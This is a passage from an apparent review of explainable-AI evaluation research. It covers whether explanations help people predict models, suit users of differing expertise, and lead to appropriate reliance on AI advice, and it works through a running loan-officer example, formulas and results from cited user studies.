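| Formula shown | $132,000 | $261,000 |
| Formula hidden | $206,000 | $239,000 |

Showing people the formula reduced their error in predicting the model by about a third when the model used two features, but not when it used eight. The people shown the eight-feature formula had the largest error.

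Even an error of $132,000 is surprisingly large, because the formula was on the screen. For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, participants only had to work out 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000, which is $840,000. Many probably estimated the answer instead of calculating it.

#### Detecting its mistakes

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. The researchers used this flaw to invent a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. The two groups who saw a formula estimated $1.48 million and $1.38 million on average, while the two who didn't estimated $1.36 million and $1.25 million. People without any model gave even lower estimates. Seeing the formula therefore made people less likely to correct a serious mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole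 US, had similar results.

The harm from transparency disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they learned about the model. It also disappeared in the fourth when a warning pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment. The results fit that account, although the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

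The researchers themselves used the formula to design an apartment that the model would overprice. Seeing inside a model can help people find its errors, but they may also need time and a reason to look. Transparency also didn't make people more willing to follow the model when it was useful. On ordinary apartments, the group that saw the two-feature formula followed the predictions no more closely than the group whose eight-feature formula was hidden.

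These early results come from students, online workers and fairly simple models. Researchers have also struggled to improve people's predictions in newer work, such as Röber and colleagues' test of interval counterfactuals on house prices. Röber and colleagues count better price estimates as better understanding, but participants could see the AI's prediction when estimating, so they may have improved just by staying closer to it.

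### The illusion of explanatory depth

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing whether they can predict it, but they may overestimate their understanding. Psychologists have found that people think they know how things like bicycles work until someone asks them to explain, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same bias in people who saw SHAP explanations.

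Participants played private lenders and explored a spreadsheet of loan requests, in which colours showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's outputs | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
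| After a test on predicting the model | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

The test had six questions with five possible answers and two with three, so someone who guessed would get 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 right, or about 1.9 out of 8. Participants averaged 2.66. Two thirds lowered their rating when they saw their results, and the average rating fell below what it had been before the explanations.

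Another 40 people did the study on a video call with a moderator. They spent about ten minutes exploring the explanations, compared with four for the online group, and answered 2.85 questions correctly on average. Almost half of them lowered their rating when they had to write down how the model worked, before they took the test. Asking people to explain a model may therefore give a more realistic rating, but only if they make an effort.

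Chromik and colleagues suggest that SHAP encourages the illusion by reducing interactions between features to one number per feature. Their study can't show whether SHAP helped people predict the model, because nobody took the test without it. Some of the final drop may also have come from disappointment with a low score on a hard test. Even so, the explanations had made people more confident that they understood the model, although their predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

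### What satisfaction scales measure

If people can't judge how well they understand a model, their ratings of its explanations may not be informative either. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this by giving some participants explanations with almost no content. The 189 participants chose the ages at which invented people should claim US Social Security pensions to get the most money. An online calculator determined the right answers, so participants had to predict its output to choose well.

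During practice, one group saw only the right answers. Another also got empty ("placebic") explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The third got "actionable" explanations, which gave a reason, such as that filing later is worthwhile because it increases the monthly payments and this person will live a long time. Nobody had explanations during the test.

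The group with actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for empty explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference from empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference from no explanation was not. The paper's abstract says that the actionable group outperformed both others, but this is true only of the bonus payments. The bonus fell by a quarter of the maximum for each year of error, so a four-year error and an eight-year error both earned nothing. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study shows what a good explanation can do but doesn't test SHAP or LIME.

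The two groups that received explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale in how satisfied they were with the AI agent. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people predicted a model better when they rated its explanation higher, although the results don't rule out a small link.

The wording of the questions explains part of this. Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction with the agent using three statements, one of which was "I enjoyed the AI agent." People can enjoy using an agent without learning anything from it. Participants who agreed more strongly that the practice had prepared them well did tend to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39). But they answered these questions after the test, which had shown them their error on each choice, so they may have been reporting how well they had done.

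Few scales have had thorough validation. Shymanski and colleagues cite one attempt, by Hoffman and colleagues, which calculated a content validity ratio for nine questions about satisfaction. In the usual version, experts say whether each question is essential to the scale:

ratio = (experts who say yes − half of all experts) ÷ half of all experts

If nine out of ten experts say yes, the ratio is (9 − 5) ÷ 5, or 0.8. A high ratio means experts think the question belongs on the scale, but it doesn't show that people who give high ratings understand more. Researchers often write their own questions too, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists such homemade scales among the field's common tools. Validating one scale doesn't validate another with different questions.

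A more useful check is to compare ratings with performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) proposes a questionnaire whose scores correlate with measures of how people and AI agents work together. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people may stop reading explanations they find tedious or confusing. But a bank that wants to know whether its officers learned anything from an explanation would need to test them, because a satisfaction scale only measures whether they liked it.

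### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

A common objection to simulation tests is that someone can predict a model's decisions without knowing how it works. If the bank's model uses only debt, but low debt and large savings nearly always go together, an officer who thinks it uses only savings will still predict its decisions correctly for most applicants. Forward simulation would hardly reveal her mistake, but counterfactual simulation would. If the researchers raised an applicant's debt without changing their savings, she would expect the same decision and be wrong.

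People can also understand a model and still fail to predict it. Everyone who saw the eight-feature formula had complete information about how the model worked, but few people can do that much arithmetic in their heads. Hase and Bansal didn't let participants look back at the training examples, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. Chromik and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to predict complex models correctly.

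People who use this test usually defend prediction as a minimum requirement. Someone who understands why the model refused one applicant should be better able to predict its decision on the next. If an explanation doesn't improve people's predictions at all, it is hard to say what it has helped them understand.

This seems right as long as officers could learn enough from the explanations to answer the test questions. An officer who has learned that debt matters most can't be expected to predict an exact score, but should know which of two applicants will score lower if they differ only in their debt. Letting participants keep notes and use a calculator would also make them less likely to fail because of poor memory or arithmetic. If the explanations still didn't improve their predictions, the bank would have little reason to claim that the explanations help its officers understand the model.

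## Does the explanation suit the user's expertise?

An explanation that teaches a new loan officer how the model behaves may add nothing for a colleague who worked it out years ago. What readers gain depends on what they already know, and they can be experts in at least three ways:

- Subject expertise is knowledge of what the model makes predictions about. A loan officer knows why borrowers stop repaying.
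- Machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work, such as knowing that a SHAP value compares an applicant with an average.
- System expertise comes from using one particular model. An officer may have noticed that the bank's model is too harsh on people who have just changed jobs, without knowing anything about machine learning.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scheme by Suresh and colleagues, which also separates formal training, practical experience and personal knowledge. A patient has personal knowledge of an illness without any medical training. Similarly, the refused applicant may be the only person who knows that one of the debts in her file was paid off last month.

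The developer, the loan officer and the applicant therefore need different things from an explanation of the same refusal:

| | Developer | Loan officer | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest expertise | Machine learning | Lending, and perhaps this model | Her own finances |
| Main question | Has the model learned something wrong? | Should I accept this refusal? | Is my file right, and what can I change? |
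| What to show | Attributions for many applicants, and how much they vary between runs | The main reasons and how certain the model is | The main reasons in everyday words, and a counterfactual |
| How to test it | Plant errors in the data and count how many the developer finds | Include unsound refusals and count how many the officer overturns | Ask her which changes would get her approved |

An explanation alone may not be enough for any of these users. *Explainable AI* (2023), which draws on interviews with professionals who develop or use AI, found that they also need access to other people, such as trusted engineers and vendors, to form a satisfying picture of a system. For example, a loan officer who is puzzled by an attribution may need a person to answer her questions more than a better chart.

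### The purpose changes what matters

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate how important 12 criteria were for different purposes, from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan evaluation. These are some of their average ratings:

| Criterion | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
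|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Helps the user decide what to do next | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Is open about its own limits | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.43 |

Fidelity was near the top for every purpose, but completeness mattered far more for an audit than for a decision about one case. The application made no significant difference, but with about seven experts per application, only a large difference would have shown up.

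Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 online workers who owned financial assets about a personal investment tool. Across the five purposes that both groups considered, these users cared more than the experts about explanations tailored to their needs (an average rating of 3.9, compared with 3.2). For decision support, they cared less than the experts about being able to ask follow-up questions (3.81, compared with 4.29). They may want the right explanation without having to ask for it.

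Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights when choosing an explanation for a purpose:

weighted score = Σ(importance × score) ÷ Σ importance

Suppose the bank is choosing between a full decision tree and a tool that lets people ask what would happen if a feature changed. The bank gives the tree 0.9 for completeness and 0.2 for answering follow-up questions, and gives the tool 0.4 and 0.7. Their unweighted averages are equal. The tree scores higher with the auditing weights (0.57 to 0.54), and the tool scores higher with the decision-support weights (0.57 to 0.49).

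A weighted average lets a good score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another. An explanation that misdescribes the model shouldn't pass just because it is easy to read, so the bank would do better to set a minimum for fidelity first. The weights are also only opinions about what would help. People often learn no more from explanations they like than from ones they don't, and they may be equally wrong about which qualities they need.

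### Testing whether an explanation fits

To find out whether an explanation suits some users better than others, researchers need to test each group of users with each type of explanation. Suppose the bank tests novice and experienced loan officers on predicting the model, with and without SHAP charts:

| | Without charts | With charts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 62% | 68% | +6 points |
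| Experts | 74% | 73% | −1 point |

If the groups are the same size, the average gain is 2.5 points, which describes neither of them. The useful number is the interaction, the difference between the two gains:

interaction = gain for novices − gain for experts = 6 − (−1) = 7 points

The average change in accuracy also depends on who takes part. If p is the share of novices, the change is 6p − (1 − p), or 7p − 1. At a bank where only 10% of officers are novices, the charts would lower average accuracy by 0.3 points, even though they raised it in a study with equal groups. The same design works for comparing two forms of explanation, such as a chart and a written reason, with one column for each.

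Interactions are hard to measure because the uncertainty in all four results adds up. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that each of the four cells in the table has 50 people. The margin of error is then 5.9 points for each group's gain and 8.3 for the interaction:

margin for the interaction = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(4 ÷ people per cell)

The novices' gain of 6 points is just statistically significant, and the experts' loss of 1 point isn't. This doesn't show that the charts help novices more than experts, because the 7-point difference between the two effects is smaller than its margin of error of 8.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the bank would need 144 people in each cell, or 576 in total, half of them experts. Extra novices can't make up for a shortage of experts, because with only ten experts in each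 expert cell, the margin would be at least 13 points however many novices took part.

Two other problems can produce a misleading interaction. Experts who already get 95% right can't improve by more than 5 points, so the test needs cases that are hard even for them. The bank also can't assign expertise at random, as it can the charts, so its experienced officers may differ from the novices in other ways, such as being older or more used to difficult applications. To check whether expertise causes the difference, the bank could train a random half of the novices and see whether they start to respond like experts.

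### Data scientists who misread the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that even many people who build models for a living read SHAP charts badly. They trained models on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company one of two tools for inspecting the models. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can look at the model itself.

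The researchers built in six problems and asked questions that should have brought them out:

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty explained mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of high earners, the recorded age was the overall average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
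| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

These counts are generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The false ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant noticed the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody did the task without a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools helped, but they clearly didn't make the problems obvious.

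Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart explaining one prediction, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half didn't understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions, as if "debt −14" were the applicant's credit score.

The researchers showed about half the respondents charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated the explanations about as reasonable. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready for use. A bank could check whether its staff read explanations by including a few scrambled ones in their training.

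People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less tiring. The two tools drew different charts of different models, so it isn't clear how much the type of explanation contributed. The design of a SHAP chart may matter too. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, note that waterfall plots show more than plain bar charts, such as how the contributions add up, but may be less simple as a result.

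In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more sceptical of them. The paper calls the link between experience and scepticism about the explanations strong, but the correlation was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the ages, while another with four years' experience saw no problems with scrambled explanations. The survey excluded people with little or no experience, so it can't show how much worse they would have done.

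A background in AI may also change how people interpret an explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe a mixed-methods study that found differences between people with and without this background, although both groups trusted numbers too much, for different reasons. A developer who tests an explanation only on other developers could therefore miss how applicants will interpret it, and an explanation full of precise figures could mislead both groups.

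### Subject experts and wrong explanations

Someone who knows the subject can sometimes tell that an explanation is wrong without knowing how the model works. For example, a radiologist can see that a highlighted region is outside the lungs. But explanations can still mislead experts. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners who analysed chest X-rays with an AI system, using saliency maps, written explanations or both. Written explanations made them rely too heavily on the AI, and adding saliency maps reduced the problem. This may be because readers easily accept fluent text, and a map prompts them to check the image again.

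The result matters for the bank, whose loan officers might prefer written reasons to charts. All the participants were practitioners, so it doesn't show that laypeople would respond differently. A study that tested each of the three formats on both novices and practitioners could find that novices need the written text to make sense of the map, or that they are even more likely than practitioners to believe it.

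An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Suppose the bank's model correctly refuses an applicant because of her debt, but the explanation given is her short employment. An experienced officer may know that one year in work rarely causes a default, and overturn the correct refusal. A novice may accept the refusal and learn a false rule about lending. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), describes how Morrison and colleagues extended measures of reliance to separate the correctness of the explanation from that of the advice.

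Novices are the least able to check an explanation, and Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, especially in complex tasks. But they also cite Morrison and colleagues in listing domain knowledge among the factors that made reliance less appropriate. Both findings can hold if novices follow too much bad advice and experts reject too much good advice. A test should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately for each group, since a single accuracy score could hide the difference.

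Healthcare studies don't settle who benefits most either. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found nine that examined the effects of experience, and those that measured performance had mixed results. In one, senior physicians did better than junior ones, while another found no significant difference between groups. In a third, adding explanations to AI advice helped the most experienced people most and hurt the least experienced. This is the opposite of the invented result in the bank example, so a designer can't assume that explanations mainly help beginners.

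### Who takes part in the studies

The review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues covers 82 studies of explanations from working AI models, all in healthcare. The participants usually knew the subject, as 75 of the studies included people with formal medical training. But the review excluded another 18 papers because their participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background judging predictions of breast cancer.

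Most studies didn't report what participants knew about AI. Only nine of the 116 groups of participants knew about both the subject and machine learning. Few participants were patients, and only three studies examined how people used explanations of their own condition. This is like the bank testing its explanations on loan officers and almost never on applicants.

Twenty-five papers had participants with different knowledge or experience, but only five analysed whether this made a difference. Many studies would have been too small to detect an effect of expertise. The average study had 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. If a study of average size used the bank's four-cell design, with scores as variable as in the earlier example, its margin of error for the interaction would be about 20 points.

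The studies also covered a narrow range of purposes. Fifty of the 82 tested explanations as support for decisions, three looked at improving a model, and one looked at auditing a model. A hospital that wants explanations to help its staff audit a model would find little relevant evidence, even though fidelity and completeness matter most for auditing.

Research on appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad advice) has the opposite imbalance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly laypeople and online workers. These studies were much larger, averaging about 309 participants, but 45% of them used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half acknowledged the limitation. The studies still provide some evidence about refused applicants, who are laypeople, but only weak evidence about loan officers or doctors.

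Researchers have mostly tested either many novices or a few experts, and neither kind of study can show how the two groups differ. Comparing results across studies doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks, models and explanations differ as well. The most useful new study would give the same explanations and cases to large groups of novices and experts. That would be expensive, but a bank or hospital with hundreds of staff could run one during ordinary training.

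### Adapting explanations to the user

If explanations help some people and hinder others, an obvious response is to give each person a suitable one. In the bank's example, showing the charts only to novices would raise the average gain from 2.5 points to 3, since the experts would no longer lose a point. That is a small improvement, and it depends on sorting people correctly. If the bank puts a share q of each group in the wrong category, then:

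average gain = ½ × 6(1 − q) − ½ × q = 3 − 3.5q

If the bank misclassifies more than one person in seven, it would do better to show the charts to everyone. Misclassification is a risk because studies mostly measure expertise by asking people to rate themselves, and usually only once. Expertise also changes. An officer who is new to the model in January may know how it behaves by June.

Adapting explanations makes more sense if the bank also has an explanation that helps its experts. If a short list of unusual features raised their accuracy by 2 points, for example, the average gain with perfect sorting would be 4 points. A fair trial would compare the adaptive system with the best single explanation for everyone, because comparing it only with no explanation would make gains that came mostly from the charts look like gains from adaptation.

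A simpler option is to let people open an explanation when they want one. Designers then don't have to guess users' expertise, but a novice who wrongly thinks she understands the model may never open it. The trial should therefore include this option and record who opens the explanation.

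## Do explanations lead people to trust the model when it is right?

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers explanations, and they start to follow the model's advice more often. This helps only if the extra advice they follow is mostly right. Experiments have had mixed results, but explanations often have little effect or make people follow the model more, whether it is right or wrong.

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, while reliance is what the user does with its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

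### When more trust is a gain

Imagine an officer who makes the right decision on 75% of applications without help. She can't tell the model's good advice from its bad advice, so she follows it on a random share of applications:

accuracy = share followed × model's accuracy + share not followed × her accuracy

If greater trust leads her to follow the model on 70% of applications instead of 50%, her accuracy rises from 82.5% to 85.5% with a model that is right 90% of the time, but falls from 67.5% to 64.5% with one that is right only 60% of the time. Her trust rose by the same amount in both cases, so the bank can't tell from a trust score whether the change helped.

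She could do better by choosing which advice to follow, but only if the model's mistakes have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow the model when it is more accurate than they are, and never when it is less accurate. But if the model is too harsh on people who have just changed jobs, an explanation that gives short employment as the main reason for a refusal could prompt her to overrule it.

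### Asking people whether they trust a model

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with a few statements. Schemmer and colleagues used four, each rated from 1 to 7. Two were general statements that the person could trust the AI and that it was trustworthy. The other two were that the person could count on the AI for reliable support and trusted it to look after their interests.

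People answered the four statements consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the answers correlate, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1), but that doesn't show that the total measures anything the bank needs to know. The last statement is about intentions, and an officer could think the model highly reliable without believing that it keeps anyone's interests in mind.

Other studies use different questions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked participants how much they agreed with a single statement about trusting the AI's suggestions. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, five used the established Trust in Automation questionnaire and four measured perceived trust in other ways.

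Researchers sometimes disagree about what the answers measure. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used a scale of "trust belief and intention" and called the result trust. A later version, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same correlation with behaviour but calls the scores "subjective reliance". In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), trust covers both people's ratings and how often they revised their predictions to match the model's. When a paper reports that explanations "increased trust", readers should therefore check whether people's answers or their behaviour changed. In Wang and Yin's loan experiment, for example, reported trust changed but reliance did not measurably change.

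### Watching what people do

Reliance is easier to observe, but there are many ways to count it. These are the main measures in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed:

| Measure | What it counts | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Final decisions that are right | 16 |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice that people follow | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first decisions that people correct by taking right advice | 10 |
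| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions that people keep despite wrong advice | 9 |
| Underreliance | Right advice that people reject | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice | 8 |
| Switch fraction | First decisions that people change after seeing the advice | 8 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final decisions when the advice differed from the first decision | 5 |

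Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on the model, but not whether they should. A loan officer who always followed the model would have perfect agreement, no underreliance and the worst possible overreliance. A study that reports only overreliance or only underreliance can therefore make poor judgement look good.

Raees and Papangelis group definitions of appropriate reliance into three views. The traditional view compares a person's final decision with the advice. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, also uses the decision the person made before seeing the advice, and counts only cases where that first decision differed from the advice. The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, uses the first decision too, but to determine whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Ten of the 22 studies use the traditional view,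 ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
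| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

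The top row shows the main weakness of the traditional view. If an officer wrongly decides to approve a loan and the model then recommends approval, her mistake counts as overreliance, although the model didn't cause it. The bottom row has the opposite problem, because she gets credit for relying on advice she may have ignored. The appropriateness view leaves out both cases. The terms can also confuse readers, because an officer who corrects her mistake by taking good advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one view and "beneficial overreliance" in another.

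All three views require someone to know the right decision. A bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it would have to test its officers on past loans with known outcomes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no right answer.

### Two ratios and a worked example

Schemmer and colleagues turn the appropriateness view into two ratios. Participants decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again:

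relative AI reliance = times people switch to right advice ÷ times they start wrong and get right advice

relative self-reliance = times people keep their right decision ÷ times they start right and get wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Suppose that explanations make the bank's officers more willing to follow the model. Their relative AI reliance rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and their relative self-reliance falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Whether they make more correct decisions depends on how many cases of each kind they face:

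| Cases | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 where they start wrong and the advice is right, 10 where they start right and it is wrong | 18 + 7 = 25 | 24 + 4 = 28 | +3 |
| 20 of each | 12 + 14 = 26 | 16 + 8 = 24 | −2 |

The officers behave in exactly the same way in both rows. The explanations help in one and do harm in the other because the model is wrong more often. For any mix of cases:

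change = 0.2 × cases where the advice could correct them − 0.3 × cases where it could mislead them

The explanations therefore help only if there are more than three cases of the first kind for every two of the second. How accurate the model must be for that depends on how accurate the officers are on their own. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model has to be right more than 78% of the time when the officers start out right on 70% of applications, and more than 86% of the time when they start out right on 80%. An explanation that improves novices' decisions could thus worsen those of experts who respond to it in the same way.

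The ratios can also show whether the officers got better at judging advice. In a decision with only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, everyone who doesn't keep a right decision has switched to the wrong one. So:

discernment = share who switch to right advice − share who switch to wrong advice = relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance − 1

Without explanations, the officers switch to right advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 30% of the time, a gap of 30 points. With explanations, those rates rise to 80% and 60%, and the gap shrinks to 20 points. The officers have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, even in the mix of cases where they make three more correct decisions.

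### What explanations did to the ratios

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received advice from a model, and half also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the model. The model was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

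| | Advice only | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Discernment | 1.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in relative AI reliance was barely statistically significant, and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. Trust, as measured by the questionnaire, hardly changed, so anyone who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

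Participants who saw no explanations switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, as can be worked out from the ratios in Schemmer and colleagues' paper. They therefore seem to have mostly ignored the model, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret their high self-reliance as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Explanations may have improved discernment, but the evidence is weak. The gain was about 7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 if the ratios are independent.

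Another experiment comes closer to the pattern in the worked example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-only explanations, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise; the fall in relative self-reliance, for instance, could have been anything from 1% to about 25%.

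A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no measurable difference between how explanations affected people's rate of following right advice and how they affected their rate of following wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If most advice is right, a score like this will rise when people follow more advice, right or wrong.

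### Explanations with nothing in them

If people follow advice more just because it comes with an explanation, what the explanation says may not matter much. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a library's copy machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed with no reason given, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was only that the researcher had to make copies, which was already obvious.

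*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

On most of the trust questions, the median answer was the same for real and empty explanations, and usually higher than with no explanations. On the most direct question, about trusting the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones, so the content of the explanations may have increased trust.

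The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups. The scenario allowed for either choice, so choosing the salad wasn't clearly overreliance. The result does suggest that an empty reason can change what people do as well as what they say. But the groups were small, all the participants had a background in IT, and the researchers reported only descriptive results.

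A poor explanation can also make people trust a model too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to humans. Those who saw the weaker explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy. People can see a mistake when a saliency map highlights the wrong part of a picture, but an empty sentence gives them nothing to disagree with. Both findings are a warning to the bank, because people's opinion of the system did not follow from how well it worked in either case.

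Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. If the bank's officers follow more advice with SHAP charts than with no explanation, but no more than with a sentence such as "The model considered the applicant's details", the content of the charts probably didn't cause the increase.

### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. They tested three designs that make people think before they accept advice. In one, people first decided alone and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they had to click a button to see it.

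The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. This is how people did on those questions:

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
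| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Thinking first reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the researchers also counted the choice of a replacement ingredient, the fall in overreliance was smaller (from 30% to 26%) and not significant.

Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time when the explanation appeared at once and 57% when they had to think first. Those who had to think first did better on the AI's mistakes, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. Making people think first seems to have made them more sceptical of the AI in general, as well as better at catching its mistakes. Every group with an AI saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to overreliance.

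Trust scores would have been a poor guide to whether people followed the AI when it was right. People who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more of its right ones. The paper also describes a trade-off in which people liked and trusted the more effective designs less, but the differences in average trust (3.91 versus 3.72 out of 5) and preference were not significant. People did find these designs more complex.

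Having to think first may help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helps others. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct decisions rose significantly, from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing which ingredient to remove.

To calculate the two ratios, researchers have to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, which is one of the designs that reduced overreliance. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review worked this way. Loan officers who see the model's recommendation as soon as they open a file may therefore rely on it more than such experiments suggest.

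### Narratives and persuasion

Written narratives are a hard test of appropriate reliance because readers tend to find them convincing. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation written by GPT-4o.

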